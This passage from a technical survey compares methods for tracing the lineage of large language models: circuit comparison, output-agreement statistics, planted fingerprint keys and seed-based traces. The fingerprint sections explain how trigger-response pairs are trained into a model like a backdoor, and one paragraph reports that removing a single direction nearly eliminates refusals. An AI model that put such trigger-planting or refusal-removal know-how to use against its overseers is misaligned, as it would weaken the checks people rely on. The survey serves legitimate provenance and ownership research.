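The circuit found also depends on arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, a widely used method, works backwards from the output, visiting the heads of each layer in some order and deleting each edge whose removal makes little difference. When Chen and colleagues varied that order, the circuits shared 174 edges, while the average circuit had 353. ACDC could therefore find a different circuit in a disguised copy with reordered heads than in the original. Another method, which scores edges by gradients, returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

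Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences reflect different computations. They used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should answer D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used five sets of tokens, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one a control mixture. Three runs for each model and token set gave 75 circuits.

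The circuits differed between bands, but also between repeated runs on the same band, and edges that ACDC found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two separate circuits.

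They also found that a common way of checking circuits is too lenient. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, not just the edges the search selected, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A tester who checked a parent's circuit in a suspect model this way could get a good score from connections that were never part of the circuit.

Different edges can carry out the same computation, so a mismatch in edges between parent and suspect is weak evidence against descent. Comparing what the circuits compute avoids that problem, but independent models that solve the same task may also compute the same thing, so a match may not indicate descent.

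### Stable components and distinctive ones

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that even EAP-IG, the leading gradient method, returns a different circuit for a new batch of prompts from the same source or for rephrased prompts. Some researchers are trying to make circuit discovery more stable. *CIRCUS* repeats the pruning with several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive all of them. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of the circuits but retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. *Certified Circuits* reruns a search on random subsets of the data and leaves out components whose inclusion is unstable.

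Stability makes a true child less likely to look unrelated, but an independent model can still look like a child because the components that every search finds may also be necessary in every model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both properties for tasks within one model, using EAP-IG and RelP, a method with a different backward signal, on six tasks in five models.

In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit made up of components found in at least half of the examples. The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove other tasks' circuits. Overlap is the number of components in both of two circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

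| Measure | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap of the two methods' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits of whole components are stable but nearly the same for every task, while circuits of neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next. Preliminary results for learned features in Gemma-2-2B resembled those for neurons.

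EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A tester who used EAP-IG on the parent and RelP on the suspect could therefore find little overlap even if the two models were identical.

A match is also weaker evidence when the circuits are mostly MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's component circuits. A circuit that consists of most of a model's MLPs will match one from an independent model of the same depth. Shared attention heads are better evidence because each layer has many heads.

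A circuit can be specific to a task without being specific to a lineage. Two of the study's five models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, are children of two of the others, which would allow a direct comparison of parent-child circuit overlap with the overlap between independent models.

### Counting the interventions a circuit claim needs

Even with the method fixed, the tester measures a circuit on a limited number of prompts. He and colleagues work out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim such as "these two heads succeed more than 90% of the time". One intervention is one pair of prompts with one swap, and it either succeeds or fails. If the set's true success rate is $\mu$ and the claimed threshold is $\tau$, each intervention gives on average

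$$D = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

units of evidence against the possibility that the true rate is only $\tau$. A test that wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$ then needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ interventions on average.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a threshold of $\tau = 0.9$, testing the pair of heads in seed 81, which succeeds 97.5% of the time, takes at least 69 interventions. Testing the pair in seed 343, which succeeds 90.5% of the time, takes about 21,000. The test by He and colleagues needed a median of 391 and 72,728 interventions respectively, partly because it also had to find the right pair among 106 candidate sets. Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

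The usual practice is to measure success on a batch of prompts and use the measured rate directly. With 100 prompts, this accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it accepted 16%. The test from He et al. accepted no such claims in 3,600 trials.

They then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and predicted how many interventions it would take to establish. They established 220 of 223 claims with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number was in the predicted range for 89% of them. In a dispute over a model's origin, both sides could likewise agree on the claim, the prompts and the maximum number of interventions before anyone tests the suspected model.

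One working set of three heads is enough to show that a model needs at most three. Showing that it needs exactly three also requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads of a model and 110,000 to 330,000 for all the pairs. With both kinds of test, He and colleagues established that Qwen2.5-1.5B recalls capital cities with exactly two heads, and that its 0.5B and 3B relatives use exactly three. Despite the work required, an exact number does little to identify a parent, since so many models need two or three heads.

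Claims that hold for many models don't help identify a particular parent either. In the five models that refused harmful requests most often, He and colleagues found that removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, with 120 to 200 interventions per model. Since all five models responded this way, the same result in a suspect model doesn't show which of them it came from.

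A claim about descent should instead name the parent's own heads, for example "heads 8.7 and 10.5 are sufficient in the suspect". The tester chooses the set before examining the suspect, so there is only one candidate to test. Fine-tuning may weaken the heads, so the threshold could be set below 90%. If a child's heads still succeed 90% of the time, nine interventions could be enough to test them against a 50% threshold. But a lower threshold is easier for an independent model to pass, so the tester needs to run the same heads in independent models before setting the threshold.

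### When outputs carry no evidence about the mechanism

He and colleagues' theory also covers claims that no experiment of a given kind can settle. $D$ measures how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If the two would produce identical data, $D$ is zero and more trials don't help.

An exact example compares two tiny networks. One has four units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. At a chosen delay after the input, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, but a measure of how strongly a system's parts act as a whole is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and zero for the chain. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to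 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

The proof extends to every recurrent network, each of which has a chain-like twin with the same outputs at any chosen delay. Matching outputs alone therefore can't establish that two networks have matching circuits. Outputs may still be useful for comparing language models, because independently trained models give different outputs.

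If a suspect model's output shifts as expected in a *CircuitPrint* test, the model may have inherited the parent's circuit, or its own components may respond to the trigger in the same way. A student trained on the parent's answers might also show the shift without inheriting any weights. The circuit gives the owner a reason to expect the triggers to keep working after fine-tuning, but the strength of the evidence for descent depends on how rarely independent models and students respond to the triggers.

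The check also depends on how the developer deploys the suspect model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* lists random sampling, refusal policies, prompt filters and differences in system prompts among the factors that can disrupt a fingerprint read from outputs. A trigger that works on the parent's raw weights may therefore fail on a child accessed through a commercial service, even if the child's circuit is intact.

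## Comparing outputs, with and without planted keys

A tester who can only exchange text with a suspect model can compare its answers with those of a candidate parent. This needs no preparation by the parent's owner, but independent models often give the same answers. An owner who planted a key in the parent can instead check whether the suspect model gives the key's secret response.

### Agreement on ordinary prompts

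Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare only the next token. They send the same $T$ short prompts to a suspect $g$ and a candidate parent $f$, and count how often the two models give the same most likely token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_t) = g(x_t)\big].$$

They choose prompts that many different tokens could continue. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model continues it with "be".

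No fixed value of $\mu$ shows descent, because heavy fine-tuning lowers a child's agreement with its parent and similar training raises the agreement between strangers. The test therefore also measures the suspect's agreement with control models, which have abilities like the candidate's but are not ancestors of the suspect. For each control it asks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with that control, using the statistic

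$$z = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agreement with control $i$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two rates. It reports descent only if the candidate beats every control, with a correction for making several comparisons.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 500 prompts, $z$ is 1.6, just short of significance at the 5% level. With 3,000 prompts, $z$ is 3.9, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tests.

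If the tester has a list of possible parents, the method finds the candidate or control model that agrees most with the suspect. It reports that model as the parent only if it is a candidate and agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model does. This version returns at most one parent, so it can't identify all the parents of a merged model.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One has 100 models derived from 10 pretrained ones, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other has 383 models derived from 57 pretrained ones, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall is the share of children whose parent the test finds.

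| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95%, and recall was 89% for the larger children and 82% for the smaller ones. Recall can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model for only 93% of the larger children and 89% of the smaller ones.

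Precision falls as the number of prompts grows because the test detects similarity, not descent. For example, an independent model might agree with the suspect on 47% of prompts because the two learned from some of the same text, while the controls agree on 45%. With 500 prompts, the test wouldn't detect the difference. With 10,000 prompts, $z$ is 2.8, and the test could report the independent model as the parent. The 5% error rate accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for real similarity that has a cause other than descent.

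Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance. Naming one parent makes a false match less likely, because the test would have to pick a wrong model that was also the one named.

### Resemblance without descent

Independent models often agree when a prompt has one obvious continuation. They can also agree when several continuations would do, because many developers train on the same public text and their models learn the same preferences from it. Models built for the same purpose also give similar answers. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical diagnosis models, which may agree because the subject leaves little room for variation.

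The two most similar pretrained models in the collection of small models gave the same next token on 64% of random prompts. The overlap fell to 16% when the tester drew 64 random prompts at a time and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. With this selection, the test also reached about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000. But the selected prompts are not independent, so the statistical guarantee no longer strictly holds.

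Good controls matter at least as much as good prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialized models for fields such as medicine and programming. A programming model's outputs will match those of any other programming model more closely than those of a general chatbot, so if all the controls are general chatbots, ordinary similarity in answers about code looks like inheritance.

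A distilled student is even harder to distinguish from a fine-tuned descendant. No choice of controls would help, because its agreement with the teacher is real and specific to that teacher. Some tests instead look for traces of the order in which a model saw its training text, since that order normally differs even between models trained on identical text.

*PhyloLM* builds a family tree of models using a method from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the continuations a model produces as variants of that gene, so the distance between two models depends on how often their variants coincide. The tree algorithm gives every model a branch, even one with no relatives in the collection, so a model's place in the tree does not by itself establish descent. Yax and colleagues also found that the distances predict benchmark scores, which makes the tree useful for estimating what a model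 can do but suggests that the distances reflect ability and training as well as ancestry.

### The Model Provenance Set

A suspect may have several ancestors among the candidates, or none. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, a preprint from February, return a set of models instead of one best match. For candidate $i$ and prompt $t$ they compute a discrepancy

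$$L_{i,t} = 1 - s\big(f_i(x_t), g(x_t)\big),$$

where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. In one version $s$ is 1 if the next tokens match and 0 otherwise. In the other, a separate model converts the tokens into vectors and $s$ is their cosine, so that words with related meanings count as partly alike.

The method then tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect compared with the rest. For each candidate, it subtracts the average discrepancy across all candidates from that candidate's own average, then divides by a measure of how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt. The lowest result, $T_{\min}$, belongs to the closest candidate.

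To judge whether $T_{\min}$ is surprisingly low, the method uses a permutation test. For each prompt, it shuffles the discrepancies among the candidates, then recalculates $T_{\min}$, and it repeats this process 1,000 times. If all the candidates were equally close to the suspect, shuffling would not tend to raise or lower $T_{\min}$, so the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a $T_{\min}$ at least as low as the real one.

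If the p-value is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.05, the method adds the closest candidate to the provenance set and tests the remaining candidates again. It stops when none of them stands out. Suppose the parent's average discrepancy is 0.40, the grandparent's is 0.50 and three unrelated models are each at 0.60. The parent stands out against the overall average of 0.54. Without the parent, the average rises to 0.575 and the grandparent stands out more than before. Once both are in the set, the three remaining models are equally distant and the method stops.

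The theorem behind the method is a coverage guarantee. If $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the set that the method returns, then as the number of prompts $N$ grows,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \Pr\big(\mathcal{M}^* \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{M}}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The theorem's stated conditions are mild: prompts are sampled independently, discrepancies are not too extreme, and no two candidates always behave identically. The important assumption is in the proof, which redefines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected discrepancy. In the example, that means only the parent, since the grandparent is further away. This definition can exclude real ancestors, because Qiu and colleagues' own measurements show similarity falling with each generation, and a merge will usually be closer to one parent than to another. It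 would also count an independent model as an ancestor if that model happened to be the closest candidate. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the method finds the closest models.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of mistake. The method will rarely leave out a true ancestor, but so would a method that returned every candidate. In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues state that the set will contain exactly the ancestors if every ancestor is closer to the suspect than every other candidate by some margin. This result needs more than the margin, because the method stops only when the remaining models are equally close to the suspect, and unrelated models of different sizes and training won't be.

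The experimental results were better than this suggests. The benchmark has 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion parameters, and each suspect's candidate list mixed its known ancestors with randomly chosen unrelated models. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the returned set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. With no ancestor on the list, the average p-value was above 0.85, which is hard to reconcile with the written procedure. Each test used 100,000 prompts, so a difference of one percentage point would be about six standard errors, and ordinary differences between unrelated models should have produced low p-values.

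The benchmark contains only chains of fine-tuned models, with no merges, although Qiu and colleagues present merging as a reason for the method. Its parent-child labels come from the entries that uploaders make on Hugging Face.

They also compared methods on the larger-model pairs that Nikolić and colleagues collected.

| Method | What the tester sees | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REEF* | activations | 0.89 | 0.83 |
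| Nikolić and colleagues | next token | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Provenance Set, matching tokens | next token | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Provenance Set, meaning of tokens | next token | 0.99 | 0.96 |

This does not show that outputs carry better evidence than activations. Qiu and colleagues had to choose a threshold for *REEF* themselves, and they set it at a CKA of 0.65, which is probably about what the independent pair OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7b scores.

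Qiu and colleagues suggest using the p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value supporting a developer who denies copying. But a high p-value shows only that no candidate on the list stood out, so the score can be just as high when the true parent is missing from the list.

### Training a key into a model

To plant a key, the owner fine-tunes the parent on pairs of a secret prompt $x_i$ and a chosen response $y_i$, minimizing

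$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which makes the model more likely to give each response after its prompt. To check a suspect, the owner sends the prompts and counts the matching responses.

A model can easily memorize a few strange prompt-response pairs, or keys, but it is harder to plant them without making them easy to detect or damaging the model. If the prompts are strings of random tokens, memorizing them hardly affects normal use, but whoever runs the model can filter out gibberish. Ordinary English prompts pass such a filter, but if the response is a random word, training has to make a very unlikely answer the most likely one in a context that resembles normal use. In Llama-3.1-8B, this noticeably lowered benchmark scores beyond 256 keys.

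*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step method called Perinucleus sampling to choose responses that are unusual but still sensible.

1. A language model writes the beginning of an ordinary sentence, which becomes the key's prompt.
2. The parent computes the probability of every possible next token.
3. The owner sets aside the most likely tokens, enough to cover 80% of the probability.
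4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the response.

One of their prompts is "Documentation is a crucial part of any project, and it's often overlooked until the", and its response begins "final stages". Before training, the parent gave the chosen responses an average probability of 1.4%. As safeguards, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones after each training step, in a ratio of one to three, and takes a quarter of the training data from text that the original model wrote.

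With this method, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 keys in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of ability. To test how many keys survive fine-tuning, they trained marked models further on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. The table shows the results for 1,024 keys.

| Response | Safeguards | Benchmark score before fine-tuning | Keys that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
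| Random token | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards protect the model's abilities but weaken the keys, because they keep the weights close to the original. With 8,192 keys, just over 60% survived the same fine-tuning.

An owner needs many keys partly because every check gives one away. Whoever runs the suspect model sees the prompt and can block it afterwards, so Nasery and colleagues treat a key as spent once somebody has used it. Having more keys also reduces false positives. An independent model can't know which of the $k=3$ tokens the owner picked, so it matches each response with a probability of at most $1/k$. If the owner requires $m$ matches out of $M$ keys, the false-positive rate is at most

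$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{k}\Big)^2\right).$$

If all ten keys match, this gives a bound of about 0.00014. The bound is cautious, since the probability of matching all ten by chance is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 0.00002.

The owner also has to allow for commercial services that may change the prompt. When Nasery and colleagues placed extra instructions around each prompt, detection fell from 99.2% to 55.1%. Training the model on the keys with a variety of such instructions brought detection back to 98.5%.

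### Survival after merging

Nasery and colleagues also averaged a Llama-3.1-8B carrying 1,024 keys with the instruction-tuned version of the model or with the unmarked original.

| Weight of the marked model | Keys left, merged with the instruction-tuned model | Keys left, merged with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
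| 10% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Slerp gave similar results at weights of 50% and above, so over 60% of the keys survive when the marked model makes up at least half of the merge. At that survival rate, the bound on the false-positive rate is practically zero. At a weight of 20%, only about 110 keys still work, fewer than the 341 that an independent model could match by luck under the bound. The owner would then have to show how often real independent models give the planted responses. That rate is much lower than one in three, since most of the independent models tested gave most of the planted responses a probability below 10%.

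MergePrint, by contrast, prepares the key for merging in advance. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, start from task arithmetic, writing the owner's model $\theta_o$ separately from the other fine-tunes $\theta_i$ of the base $\theta_b$:

$$\theta_m = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o-\theta_b) + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i-\theta_b).$$

The owner would like to train $\theta_o$ so that $\theta_m$ gives the planted response, but can't know which other models will go into the merge. Yamabe and colleagues use the base as a stand-in for all of them. Setting every $\theta_i$ equal to $\theta_b$ makes the sum vanish and leaves a simulated merge,

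$$\tilde\theta = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o - \theta_b).$$

They then adjust the owner's weights until the simulated merge gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\theta_o' = \arg\min_{\theta_o}\ \mathcal{L}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when $y$ is likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a tenth of the owner's changes must be enough to produce the response. If the effect on the logits is roughly proportional to the change in the weights, a key that raises the right logit by 5 points in the simulated merge raises it by 50 in the owner's full model. The margin protects the key when other models dilute it.

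Leaving out the other models is reasonable when they are ordinary fine-tunes, because their task vectors are usually nearly perpendicular to the owner's and so rarely cancel the key. It is riskier when one of them has changed a lot. The key survived in equal merges of up to seven Llama-2 models, except when TIES was used and the merge included Swallow-7B, which had continued pretraining in Japanese.

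Before changing any weights, Yamabe and colleagues also search for a prompt that already pushes the simulated merge towards the response but doesn't push the base towards it:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ \mathcal{L}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x),y\big) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(p_{\theta_b}(\cdot\mid x),y\big).$$

For this step they set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and $\lambda$ to 0.001. Training then takes only 18 steps and barely affects the model's benchmark scores. However, the search produces 32-token prompts that are mostly gibberish, which a filter for unusual input could catch. Nasery and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem.

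The table gives the share of sampled answers that began with the planted word, for one key in each of four merges.

| Marked model | Merged with | Task arithmetic, 10% weight | Task arithmetic, 50% weight | TIES, 10% weight | TIES, 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | WizardMath-7B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abel-7B | Shisa-7B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
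| Shisa-7B | Abel-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Instructional Fingerprinting, an older method that doesn't simulate merging, scored 0.08 in the first of these merges at half weight with task arithmetic. Yamabe and colleagues explain the failure for Abel by noting that the TIES merge didn't work properly. Abel specializes in mathematics, and the merged model got only 6% on a mathematics test, so nobody would have a reason to steal it. This explanation fits that merge well, but at 30% weight the key had also vanished while the merge still scored 20%.

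Yamabe and colleagues measure how reliably one key works, so their rates can't be compared directly with those of Nasery and colleagues, who count how many keys survive. When Yamabe and colleagues planted 20 keys in WizardMath and merged it at half weight, 17 worked at least 96% of the time and the other three worked at most 17% of the time.

The training also protects against other changes. The WizardMath key still worked every time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, after 8-bit quantization and after pruning half of the weights, but pruning 60% removed it. Instructional Fingerprinting scored 0.34 after the same Alpaca fine-tuning. The seven other models that Yamabe and colleagues checked never gave the planted response, but seven models are too few to estimate a low false-positive rate.

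### Forged claims and other kinds of mark

A dishonest claimant could look for prompts that happen to draw odd answers from someone else's model and present them as planted keys. Chain and Hash, a method by Russinovich and Salem, makes this harder by preventing the claimant from choosing the responses. A cryptographic hash of all the prompts and a secret determines each response, so changing one prompt changes the responses to the others. Nasery and colleagues say their keys can use the same idea, with a hash that selects which of the three tokens to plant.

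The protection depends on the number of keys. With ten keys and three possible tokens each, a forger who has found prompts where the suspect always gives one of the three could try different secrets until all ten match. This would take about 59,000 attempts, which a computer can make in well under a minute. With a hundred keys, the search is infeasible.

A thief can also plant a new key in a stolen model and claim to be the owner. Yamabe and colleagues found that the first key still worked after they planted 19 more, so the thief's model would respond to both parties' keys. The owner's original would respond only to the owner's key, which shows whose version came first.

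*EverTracer* uses memorized text in place of triggers. The owner fine-tunes the model on ordinary passages and later checks whether the suspect gives them unusually high probabilities. Attackers use the same signal to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The suspect gives no strange responses that someone might notice, but the tester needs its probabilities, not just its text. The passages also have to stay private, since an independent model trained on them would also test positive.

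*LineageMark* gives each contributor to a model its own mark. This works only if marks from different contributors can coexist, and MergePrint offers some evidence that they can. Yamabe and colleagues merged two models that had different keys with a third that had none, and both keys worked at least 93% of the time, even when one of the marked models had a weight of only 10%.

### What a key reveals about the rest of the model

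Agreement on ordinary prompts reflects a model's general behaviour, so it tends to fall as a developer changes more of the model. A planted key tests for a marker that the owner chose and reveals little about how much else the suspect inherited. Yamabe and colleagues deliberately train their key to work as well in a merge that gives the owner's model a tenth of the weight as in a complete copy. A suspect that gives the right response every time could therefore be either such a merge or a complete copy.

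The number of surviving keys is only a rough guide to parentage. If 80% of Nasery and colleagues' keys still work, the suspect might be a merge in which the marked model has a weight of about 60%, or a complete copy that was fine-tuned on instructions. If none work, the suspect may still be a child, because the developer may have started from a version without keys or removed them on purpose.

Unlike agreement between outputs, a key shows the direction of descent, and it can also identify a particular copy. Nasery and colleagues consider an owner who plants a different selection of keys in the copy given to each company. Companies that pool their copies could spot the keys by looking for prompts on which the copies disagree. The researchers therefore assign each key to about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random, so that any small group will have some keys in common. In a simulation with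 2,048 copies and three colluding companies, about 500 keys per copy were enough to identify at least one of the three almost every time.

Keys can also help to separate children from distilled students. Yamabe and colleagues expect a student not to learn the key, because people collecting a teacher's answers to normal questions will almost never send the secret prompt. A suspect that agrees closely with a marked model but doesn't respond to its keys may therefore be a student, or it may be a child that has lost the keys.

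## Traces of one training run's random choices

Independent models can agree because they learned from the same text, and better prompts or controls only partly correct for this. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its child. They therefore look for traces of a training run's random choices instead of similar behavior. A run starts from randomly drawn weights, and developers usually shuffle the training examples randomly. Independent runs normally don't share these random choices, even when they use the same data and architecture.

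A tester who knows a training run's random choices can calculate how likely a match with them would be by chance. For example, the developer may have shuffled the training examples. A model that took nothing from that run cannot depend on the shuffle, so the real order should fit it no better than a random reordering would. A permutation test, like the one that Qiu and colleagues use, compares the fit of the real order with the fits of many random reorderings. If the real order fits better than all of 999 reorderings, the p-value is 0.001. The p-value is valid whatever the training data contain, and the test needs no control models.

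The calculation shows that a model depends on a particular random draw, but this doesn't by itself establish descent, because a developer who reuses a draw for several models leaves the same trace in all of them. Cisco's definitions accordingly list a shared random seed, the number that determines the draws, as a similarity that doesn't count as provenance.

### How an untrained network gets its preferences

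In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random token sequences to untrained networks and found that the networks predicted some tokens far more often than if every token were equally likely. A GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion parameters, initialised from one seed, favoured token 23,062 at all three sequence lengths they tried. Initialised from another seed, it favoured token 20,694, which was the top prediction for up to 10.2% of the sequences.

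They traced the bias to the MLPs. In a simple MLP, the function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neurons' average activity is positive. The output matrix turns this average into the same vector for every input, and the random weights determine that vector's direction. Li and colleagues proved that, after one such layer without normalization or a residual stream, the outputs for two unrelated random inputs have an expected cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. The cosine approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. If $\sigma$ treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the expected cosine stays at zero.

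Attention then strengthens the bias. An untrained head gives roughly equal weight to all earlier positions, so it averages their vectors. Averaging $T$ vectors preserves the part they share and shrinks the squared length of the rest by a factor of $T$. The cosine becomes

$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1-1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens, the same value that Li and colleagues measured in their simplified network. In a full 12-layer network the average cosine was 0.46. It was 0.25 with the attention layers removed and almost zero with the MLPs removed.

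The bias was much weaker in a small Llama-type network, where the top token ranked first for at most 0.09% of the sequences and changed with the sequence length. A test for Llama-type models therefore can't rely on a favoured token alone.

### SeedPrints

SeedPrints, the method of Tong and colleagues, looks for this bias in trained models. It feeds the same random vectors to the candidate parent and the suspect in place of token embeddings, and records either the logits or the final activations. For each model, it selects the output coordinates with the lowest average values, then keeps those selected in both. It rescales the kept values for each input so that they sum to one. For each coordinate, it calculates Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often the two models rank a pair of inputs in the same order. Finally, it tests whether these correlations are higher than those between two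 tables of random numbers.

After training, the average rank correlation with the untrained model was only about 0.006. For Kendall's tau, this would mean that the two models order a pair of inputs the same way 50.3% of the time instead of 50%. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically moves tau by about 0.007, so the test has to combine many coordinates to detect a correlation this small.

To check that the signal survives training, Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer Llama-type and Qwen-type models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Every trained model matched its own starting weights at a threshold of $p<0.01$. Models with different seeds didn't match, even when they saw the same data in the same order. Intermediate checkpoints also matched later ones.

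Tong and colleagues then trained one of the Llama-type models further on computer code. SeedPrints still recognized it, while *REEF*, the standard-deviation curves and two weight comparisons from *HuRef* all missed it at a threshold of 0.8. They conclude that existing methods track training data rather than lineage. Their Qwen-type results don't fully support this, because the curves and both weight comparisons recognized the child trained on code, with scores of at least 0.976. However, the curves also scored an unrelated model at 0.916.

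The results for public children of Llama-2-7b show how the signal fades.

| Child of Llama-2-7b | Further training | SeedPrints p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million tokens | $1.3\times10^{-41}$ |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | $1.5\times10^{-96}$ |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | $4.1\times10^{-100}$ |
| Meditron-7B | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.002 |

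CodeLlama still passes, but only by a factor of five, so a child with much more training could fail.

The p-values also aren't computed by retraining models with new seeds. They may be too small, because the test treats each coordinate's correlation as independent evidence, although a network's coordinates can move together. Tong and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models from different seeds across the two architectures. In their t-test on the final activations, three pairs had a p-value below 0.05, where chance predicts about one. None had a p-value below 0.01, but zero false positives in 18 comparisons is compatible with a false-positive rate of 15%.

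On a benchmark of 58 public models from six families, SeedPrints reached an AUROC of 0.992, no better than the standard-deviation curves (0.995). The "distilled" models in that benchmark include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which started from Qwen's weights, so they don't show how the test classifies a student model trained from scratch.

The paper on untrained networks repeats the main SeedPrints experiments, but it is not an independent replication because all four people who wrote it also worked on SeedPrints. Tong and colleagues describe selecting the coordinates with the lowest average values and Li and colleagues describe selecting the highest, yet both report identical p-values, so at least one description probably doesn't match the experiments.

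The tester needs access to both models' internals, and the models must have the same width. Reordering the residual stream's coordinates would defeat the test, as it does the refusal-direction test. Comparing logits instead wouldn't help, because the entries of each random input vector would be in the wrong order for the reordered model.

A match cannot show which model came first. Two models might also match even if neither developer used anything from the other's training, because developers who use the same code, model size and seed would start from identical weights.

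### The order of the training examples

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the random order in which a model saw its training examples. Later training partly overwrites the model's memory of earlier examples, so it gives slightly higher probabilities to examples it saw late. They call this memory palimpsestic, after parchment that has been erased and written on again. A child model inherits the pattern with its parent's weights.

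The test needs the parent's training examples $x_i$ and the step $t_i$ at which the parent saw each one. The tester obtains the probability $\mu(x_i)$ that the suspect gives to each example, and computes

$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big),$$

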